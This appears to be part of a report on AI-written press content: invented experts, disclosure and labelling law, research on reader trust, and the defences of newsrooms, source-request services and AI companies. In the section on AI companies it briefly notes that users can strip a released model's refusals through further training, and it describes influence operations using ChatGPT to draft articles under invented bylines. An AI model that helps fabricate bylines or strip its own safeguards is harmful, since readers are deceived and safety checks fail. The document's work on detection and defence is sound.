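The NY FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in early 2026, would require news organisations to label articles that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person review them before publication. Any such law would face a constitutional challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A label is a much smaller intrusion than a reply, but the government would still be forcing newspapers to print it.

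### Professional codes and press regulators

Professional codes go further than the law. The PRSA, the main American association for publicists, tells members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. The PRCA, a trade association based in Britain, expects members to make sure that the real interest of any organisation they work for is adequately declared. The CIPR, which represents individual practitioners in Britain, requires honesty and tells members to check information before distributing it.

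The PRSA no longer enforces its code through complaints. It can expel a member whom a court or government agency has already punished for conduct that breaks the code, but this power is of little use against conduct that no law covers. The PRSA responded to Movchan Agency's invention of 15 publicists by advising agencies to set clear guidelines for using and disclosing AI. Its account mentions no sanction against the agency.

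British associations can act on complaints. In 2017, the PRCA expelled Bell Pottinger, then one of the country's best-known PR firms, over a campaign in South Africa for a company owned by the Gupta family. The association found that the campaign was likely to inflame racial discord. Clients left, and the firm went into administration within days. The case shows that expulsion can hurt a firm whose clients care about its reputation, but the association can't expel an agency that has never joined.

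Most large British newspaper publishers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which enforces the Editors' Code. The code requires papers to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and to correct significant errors. A quote from a psychologist who doesn't exist would be hard to defend under that rule, but an opinion that a real academic holds would be easier to defend, even if a PR firm suggested it.

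IPSO can order a correction and dictate where it appears. It can also fine a publisher up to £1 million, but only for serious and systemic failures. Impress, a smaller regulator, has a more specific rule that requires its members to identify paid content and declare significant conflicts of interest. Neither regulator has power over the PR firm that sent the material.

### One op-ed under each rule

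Suppose a property company wants to stop a national law limiting rent increases. It pays a PR firm, which has a language model draft an op-ed. A housing economist at a university reads the draft, agrees with it and signs it without being paid. A small weekly paper prints it without charge, and nobody mentions the company to the editor.

The table treats the company, the firm and the paper as being in whichever country's rules are under discussion.

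| Rule | Who must disclose what | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK bans on disguised paid articles | Probably nobody, as the article promotes no product | The company pays for an article recommending its flats |
| FTC endorsement rules | Nobody, as the article is a policy argument | The company pays the economist to recommend its flats |
| US broadcast rules | Nobody, as this is a newspaper | A radio station accepts the text as a free script |
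| FARA | Nobody, as the client is American | For a foreign client, the firm may have to register and label the article |
| UK foreign influence scheme | Nobody, as no foreign power is involved | For a foreign ministry, the firm must register unless the article makes the ministry's role clear |
| EU political advertising rules | The firm may have to name the company to the paper, and the paper may have to label the article | Nobody pays for the article's preparation or publication |
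| Laws on false identity | Nobody, as the economist is real | The firm invents the economist |
| EU AI Act | The firm must label the text as AI-written unless the exception applies | Someone checks the facts and the paper takes editorial responsibility |
| PRSA and PRCA codes | A member firm should disclose the company's interest | The firm isn't a member |

So the company can stay hidden in Britain, or at the federal level in the United States, without anyone breaking these laws. The economist has no general legal duty to mention the company either, although a university may have its own rules on outside interests.

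The EU's political advertising rules are the most likely to expose the company, but they don't fit this case well. They assume a chain of businesses selling advertising services, each passing the sponsor's name to the next. A newspaper that receives a free article from an economist may not know it is in such a chain, and a court might decide that it isn't.

Under the AI Act, the PR firm is the deployer because it decided to use the model. The property company isn't a deployer if it left that decision to the firm, and neither is a newspaper that only prints the text. If the economist checks every figure and the newspaper accepts editorial responsibility, the exception probably applies and readers see no AI label. If the economist only skims the draft and the editor only corrects punctuation, the firm should label it. The Commission encourages publishers to keep such labels, but a newspaper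 that removes one doesn't breach Article 50.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* (2026) advises companies to settle by contract who is responsible for labelling. A small paper that takes op-eds by email seldom has a contract with the contributor, let alone with a PR firm it has never heard of. Even with a label, readers would not know about the property company.

If the client were a foreign ministry, the economist would have reason to ask questions. Under the British scheme, anyone who does political work under an unregistered arrangement can commit an offence if they know, or ought to know, that a foreign power is behind it. Someone with grounds for suspicion should check that the arrangement is registered, though the Home Office doesn't expect people to investigate every client.

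### What labels do to readers' trust

AI labels seem to reduce trust more than they reduce persuasion. In the experiments on policy messages described earlier, readers changed their minds by about the same amount whether or not they knew AI had written the text. Other researchers have looked at what readers think of the article and its publisher.

In *"Or they could just not use it?"*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans news articles with and without a label saying that AI had generated them. Readers trusted the labelled articles less, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or fair. Most of the loss was among people who already trusted the news more. The loss largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to produce it, which suggests that readers wanted a way to check the text.

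Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on headlines with almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false, because they assumed that AI had done everything without supervision. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

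That assumption would be unfair to a charity volunteer who used a chatbot to tidy up an announcement and then checked it. It would be more accurate under the EU's rules, because text that a person has properly reviewed usually needs no label. The EU's icons also distinguish "generated" from "modified" text. In user tests for the code, people found icons with these words clearer than icons without them.

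A label has no effect unless readers notice it. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people an advertisement that carried a disclosure but was designed to look like a news article. Only 17 recognised it as advertising. Disclosures in the middle or at the bottom worked better than ones at the top, perhaps because people skip to the headline and text. The EU code's suggested positions for labels on articles are all at or near the top.

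The strongest objection to AI labels is that honest people bear the cost. Someone who discloses loses some trust for certain, and someone who hides it loses trust only if caught. The University of Arizona experiments that Pachal cites found that being exposed by someone else did more damage than admitting to using AI. Whether that is enough to encourage honesty depends on the risk of exposure:

hiding AI use pays if the chance of exposure < trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost if exposed

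Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a publicist by 10 points on some scale, and exposure lowers it by 20. Hiding then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. If the chance is only 5%, exposure would have to lower trust by 200 points, 20 times as much as disclosure, before disclosure became the better choice. Detectors raise the chance of exposure, but most editors don't test every article, and few of the flagged American newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked had disclosed anything.

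The EU's exception softens this objection, since careful users can avoid the label by checking their work. But dishonest users can easily claim that they checked theirs. A publisher must have a review policy, but under the code it doesn't have to document the review of each article, so a regulator may struggle to prove that nobody read a particular article.

A duty to name the client would distribute the burden differently. It would hardly affect the volunteer who writes for a village charity, because the charity's name is already at the top of the release, but it would significantly weaken the property company's position, since readers would judge the economist's argument knowing who had paid for the draft. The rule would need exceptions for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tenant who asks a campaign group to help write about a landlord. It would still depend on senders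 telling the truth, but an editor could at least ask every contributor the same question and hold them to the answer.

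## Defences in newsrooms, source-request services and AI companies

Asking contributors to disclose who paid them works only if they answer honestly. A dishonest pitch can still fail if the company that runs the language model closes the sender's account, the service that carries the message rejects it, or a journalist rings the expert before publishing. Many of these defences have tightened since Press Gazette wrote about Barbara Santini in April 2025, but hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

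### Bans and refusals by AI companies

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Iran-linked accounts whose users had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the users had ChatGPT check and revise the articles and write the covering letters to editors. They targeted small and medium-sized online outlets around the world.

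Many honest freelancers ask chatbots for the same help as deceptive publicists. A model can refuse a request that reveals the deception, as ChatGPT did when a user wanted to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. But a publicist who asks for 100 words of pruning advice from a gardener with 25 years' experience types the same request whether or not the gardener exists. Investigators therefore have to look for patterns across many requests, and even those can be ambiguous. OpenAI found that the people behind Stop News, a covert campaign, also made advertisements for what looked like ordinary Russian companies. It thought they might be a marketing firm that ran covert campaigns as a sideline.

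Bans also tend to come late. One of the seven Iranian bylines, Michael Harrison, had already come to light in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. After OpenAI banned the Russian users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) reported that the institute's website was still online. OpenAI's models had not written the site's content, so the ban could not stop the site from getting new material. In October, OpenAI exposed another Russian operation, which ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its users mainly wanted help writing reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Closing those accounts may therefore have disrupted the operation's internal reporting more than its propaganda.

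A developer has even less control once it lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who runs the model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close, and the developer never sees their requests. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but a skilled user can remove those refusals with more training. The campaign described to ChatGPT by a user linked to Chinese law enforcement already ran on such models.

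OpenAI's reports also cover little commercial deception. Inventing an expert, such as a plumber, to earn links hardly fits the company's definition of an influence operation. Yet the roughly 50 experts Press Gazette named in January had appeared more than 1,000 times, about ten times as often as the Iranian network's journalists.

### Source-request and distribution services

ResponseSource had checked the organisation that put Santini forward, but still allowed her on the service. In Waugh's *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (2025), Tom Ritchie, president of the service's parent company, says the customer she was attached to also had real spokespeople and used the service legitimately. ResponseSource can't see messages between publicists and journalists once they are in touch by email. Ritchie said the company took "immediate action" when the case came to light,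 but he would not name the customer.

He also said that ResponseSource was building a new version in which journalists could mark down a dubious source. Each source might have a credibility score, based partly on whether they had proved their education. Proving her education would have been a problem for Santini, who claimed an Oxford degree. But the journalists' ratings might have helped her, because she gave busy reporters usable comments for several years and they had no reason to mark her down until someone discovered the deception.

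Qwoted sends messages through its own servers, so it can see when one account pitches unusually often. Its staff also look for people who comment far outside their field. Waugh found that Dan Brown, supposedly of a London cleaning company, had appeared in more than 40 articles and given advice on human resources as well as dishwashers. The company did not respond to requests to speak to him. According to Ponsford, Qwoted now warns journalists when an answer looks AI-written or arrives suspiciously fast.

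Qwoted initially offered its text detector to publicists too. It has since limited their access because, according to its chief executive, bad actors kept adjusting their text until it passed. Pressflow runs its equivalent in the background to flag automated or irrelevant replies, so that staff can close the accounts that sent them.

The services' rejection counts don't show how many fake sources they miss. Dr Eleni Nicolaou, the invented art therapist, appeared in print repeatedly before Qwoted removed her. Stricter checks also make the services less appealing. Darryl Willcox, who founded ResponseSource and sold it in 2018, told Waugh that people value its speed and simplicity and that authentication would slow it down. Publicists pay to use ResponseSource, so turning them away reduces its income.

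Press release distributors face the same conflict. MyJobQuote was a major client of Cision and sent one or two releases a day through it to thousands of journalists. Cision's terms prohibit false or misleading content, but Cision removed dozens of MyJobQuote's releases only after Press Gazette exposed the experts in them, as Waugh (2025) reports in *Cision investigates and MyJobQuote maintains silence over fake experts network*. Some of the releases had also appeared on Google News, which is meant for genuine publishers.

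### Newsroom lists, forms and phone calls

Reach's titles had published MyJobQuote's experts more than 200 times. Reach is now building a database of PR agencies that its journalists trust, according to Influence's *Reach is building a whitelist of trusted PR agencies* (2026). Any of its about 1,800 British journalists can vouch for an agency. Material from listed agencies goes through checks faster, while experts from other agencies face more questions, the first being whether they are real people. Reach has also added a check for anyone it quotes as an expert on health or money.

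David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, says the database is not a blacklist. Ponsford reports that Reach has been developing a blacklist as well, and PRWeek's *Fake AI ‘experts’* says the company considered blocking emails from domains it doesn't trust. Blocking takes little effort and stops a persistent sender who keeps using the same address. It is much less effective against agencies that keep changing addresses, or that buy new domains, as Movchan Agency did.

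A trusted list avoids that problem because a new address gets no privileges. But Higgerson also told Influence that agencies Reach works with regularly had unknowingly passed on invented experts whose quotes came from third parties. If those agencies are on the list, the next invented expert they pass on may get a quicker check than a real expert from an unknown agency.

Yahoo News requires its writers to submit a form with LinkedIn and website links for every new interviewee. This requirement would have caused trouble for MyJobQuote's gardener Fiona Jenkins, who had no LinkedIn page, but it would be less effective against someone more careful. Qwoted's *How to catch AI fakes before quoting them* includes a plausible invented profile that its staff made in under ten minutes. Press Gazette's editor, Dominic Ponsford, still recommends LinkedIn because it is harder to forge than some other evidence,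 while Higgerson says a LinkedIn profile is no longer enough.

Reach is also giving its journalists software that checks who sent an email and looks for evidence that the sender exists beyond pages that only cite one another. *How Reach and Immediate are rising to the AI disinformation challenge* quotes Gary Rogers of Reach describing the software's results as red flags for a journalist to follow up. Reach has not published how many invented experts the software finds or how many real ones it flags.

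Other journalists have gone back to verifying sources by phone. Rosie Taylor once asked for comments on car hire and received three near-identical replies with identical headshots. She now accepts emailed comments only from people she knows and trusts or can verify by phone (Waugh, 2025, *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*). One news agency asked a publicist to have her client email it directly to confirm that the comments were genuine.

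Speaking to a source doesn't prove who they are. A PR firm arranged for the Telegraph to interview a rich banker supposedly struggling to pay school fees. The newspaper withdrew the interview after learning that he had lied about his identity.

An impostor can also use a real person's record as their own. In June 2026, Science published an article about heartbeats and the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British journalist. Someone else had written it and used her past work as credentials, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*. Editors and interviewees had dealt with the impostor only by email. A search for Williams would have turned up a suitable career, but a call to her would have exposed the deception. Editors at several other magazines noticed odd pitches and alerted her. She posted a warning on LinkedIn, and Science removed the article three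 months after publishing it. The article was accurate, but Williams wondered how many editors no longer wanted to work with her.

### AI rules for outside writers

After the Wall Street Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-assisted op-ed, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 American newspapers whether they would do the same. None of those who replied said yes, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. Outlets still draw the line in different places:

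| Outlet | What outside writers may use AI for |
|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Writing and editing, if the argument is the author's own |
| The Oregonian | Polishing, but not producing the argument or the draft |
| Los Angeles Times | Research and reporting, but not text |
| USA Today | Basic spelling and grammar |
| Undark | No generated or line-edited text, even in a pitch |

Since 2025, Undark, a small digital science magazine, has required contributors to tick a box confirming they have read its policy. Its editor, Tom Zeller Jr., writes in Columbia Journalism Review that this "hasn't mattered" and that well-known journalists and academics also send in AI-written work. The Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector, but its editorial pages editor is certain it has unknowingly published AI-written pieces.

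These rules take almost no effort to write, and they give an editor a clear reason to reject or withdraw an article. They also deter honest people who would otherwise have assumed that using AI was acceptable. They won't stop someone who has invented a columnist, because that person will falsely declare that they followed the rules.

Asking contributors about AI can also fail to reveal the client. Helen Jung of the Oregonian points out that newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for officials and executives. A newspaper that asks only about AI would accept an article that a landlords' association wrote without it and submitted under one member's name, and might reject one by a tenant who used a chatbot to fix her English.

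### Deletions, public lists and search engines

When newsrooms find that they have quoted an invented expert, they often delete the article. Yahoo News deleted or amended more than a dozen after the Santini investigation, and the BBC, Reach and News Corp took down stories featuring MyJobQuote's experts. Deletion stops new readers from finding the advice on that site, and probably stops an AI assistant from citing that page. But someone who has already put down essential oils for rats won't learn from an error page that the oils don't work. Publishing a correction at the old address would take little more effort and would let readers know why the story was removed.

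Press Gazette publishes a list, the PR Hall of Shame, so that newsrooms can use what others have discovered. Journalists can check a name against it in seconds, and anyone who thinks they were listed unfairly can contact Press Gazette. Exposure seems to have stopped Santini from being quoted, since Press Gazette had found no new quotes from her two months after the first article. But that is only one case, and a company can invent a new name in minutes.

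In their joint letter to three journalists' organisations, the CIPR and PRCA suggested looking up unfamiliar publicists in their membership registers. Both bodies have codes of conduct, and the CIPR warns that putting forward an invented expert could lead to public expulsion (Waugh, 2026, *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation*). However, membership is voluntary. The CIPR has just over 11,000 members, and about 78,800 people work in British public relations, so its register can cover only about one in seven. A client may also have fooled a listed publicist.

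Google could do more than any newsroom to remove the motive for inventing experts. In May 2025, it changed its guidelines to penalise sites with made-up authors or owners. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director who had given a conference talk on creating such people, told Waugh that the change would tempt more sites to do it, because it proved that author profiles affect rankings. She said weak profiles would now fail quickly, while good ones would escape detection. The rule concerns profiles on a company's own site, and its published wording does not make newspaper links less valuable, so companies still have a motive to invent experts to earn them.

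### Who should have checked

In April 2025, Reach said its journalists trusted databases, agencies and brands to verify their experts, and that those checks had "fallen short". Cision described itself as a distribution platform. Willcox blamed "lazy journalists", and Alex Cassidy of NeoMam has argued that even minimal scrutiny would keep most of this material out. IPSO, the press regulator, holds publishers accountable for what they print, whoever supplied it.

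Cassidy is largely right about household experts. A few minutes' search should have raised doubts about Fiona Jenkins. Science's impostor and the people who answered the phone and lied were harder to catch.

But a few minutes is a lot for a junior reporter who has to produce ten stories a day. A ten-minute check on each story would take 100 minutes, more than a fifth of an eight-hour day. The reporter can't find that time without writing fewer stories, so whoever set the quota bears more of the responsibility. Gerald Bowey, president of the Chartered Institute of Journalists, made a similar point in CIPR's *Professional bodies join forces to call for renewed commitment to accuracy* (2026), urging publishers to give journalists enough time for extra scrutiny.

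Checking people before their comments reach hundreds of newsrooms would also take much less time. Cision could have called MyJobQuote's 15 doubtful experts in two and a half hours, at ten minutes per call. Checking the expert separately for each of the roughly 600 articles would have taken journalists about 100 hours. Jane Hunt, who runs the PR agency JBH, accepts much of this responsibility in Influence's *The rise of fake experts is undermining trust in media* (2026), saying publicists should make verification easy and arrange direct contact with any expert who has little online presence.

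The people who can check most easily are paid by the client, so a newspaper can't safely assume that they have checked, even though it can reasonably demand that they do.

### What two or three people can do

The BBC's verification team has about 60 reporters, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Antiwar.com, an American opinion site funded by small donations, has few staff. It began receiving articles from invented writers in the spring of 2026, and Anzalone (2026) describes what happened in *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site*.

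Somebody alerted the site to two suspicious authors it had published. Its staff tried AI detectors, but these flagged too much clean, well-organised writing. The staff instead began contacting people whose articles were flagged, and some refused to speak on the phone. In July, an article by one author arrived from another author's email address. The staff had ChatGPT review a year of opinion pieces and the original Word files, and it picked out two groups of authors whose work and submission histories looked suspicious.

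In November, OpenAI's investigators emailed the site about an Iranian operation, and the names they supplied included both authors in the first group. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said the second group looked like a separate operation using a similar approach. Small newsrooms rarely get such good outside support for their suspicions, though the email confirmed only those about the first group. The case also supports AI companies sharing names with editors, because a small site can act on a name immediately.

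Antiwar.com now runs every submission through ChatGPT and either rejects flagged ones or calls the author, partly to find out whether they wrote the article. Anzalone calls the work a burden. A small paper can reduce it by checking only what it plans to print. If it receives 300 pitches a week and uses four from strangers, spending ten minutes on every pitch would take 50 hours, almost half of three reporters' working week, while checking only those four would take 40 minutes.

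| Check | Time | Probably stops | Probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look the name up on Press Gazette's list | A minute | An invented expert whom someone has already exposed | A new name |
| Search for the person and their business | A few minutes | Fiona Jenkins | The impostor using Caroline Williams's name |
| Call a number the editor found independently | Ten minutes | The Williams impostor | A real landlord whose association drafted the op-ed |
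| Ask who drafted the article and who paid | One question | A client that an honest contributor hadn't thought to mention | Anyone willing to lie |

The times are rough guesses, and nobody has tested these checks on a sample of real and invented contributors. But a newspaper with three reporters could run all four on the unfamiliar contributors it publishes. It probably couldn't maintain its own database of agencies or investigate every suspicious email.

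Relying on familiar people is easier still, so newcomers risk being shut out. Brendan Maher, features editor of Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review that he has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and that he hates how this hurts junior people. Hunt expects Reach's list to favour large agencies over freelancers and small firms. Higgerson responds that an agency of any size can find a Reach journalist to vouch for it. That helps a small agency with a few good contacts, but not a charity volunteer sending a first press release.

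A large publisher may only take longer to reply to an unlisted sender, but a paper with nobody free to make the extra checks could easily never reply.

A call is a fairer check than a list of known contacts because an honest stranger can pass it. It can also reveal what a search can't. Undark's editors once insisted on speaking to a writer who had pitched a polished article about American conscription during the Vietnam War. They reached a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and didn't know the material in her own pitch.

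Local papers can more easily meet unfamiliar sources in person than national ones can. If a village charity's volunteer writes to the Southern Illinoisan for the first time, for example, a reporter can meet her at the event she is publicising. A new freelancer in another country, with no published work and a poor phone connection, has a much harder time proving that she is real.
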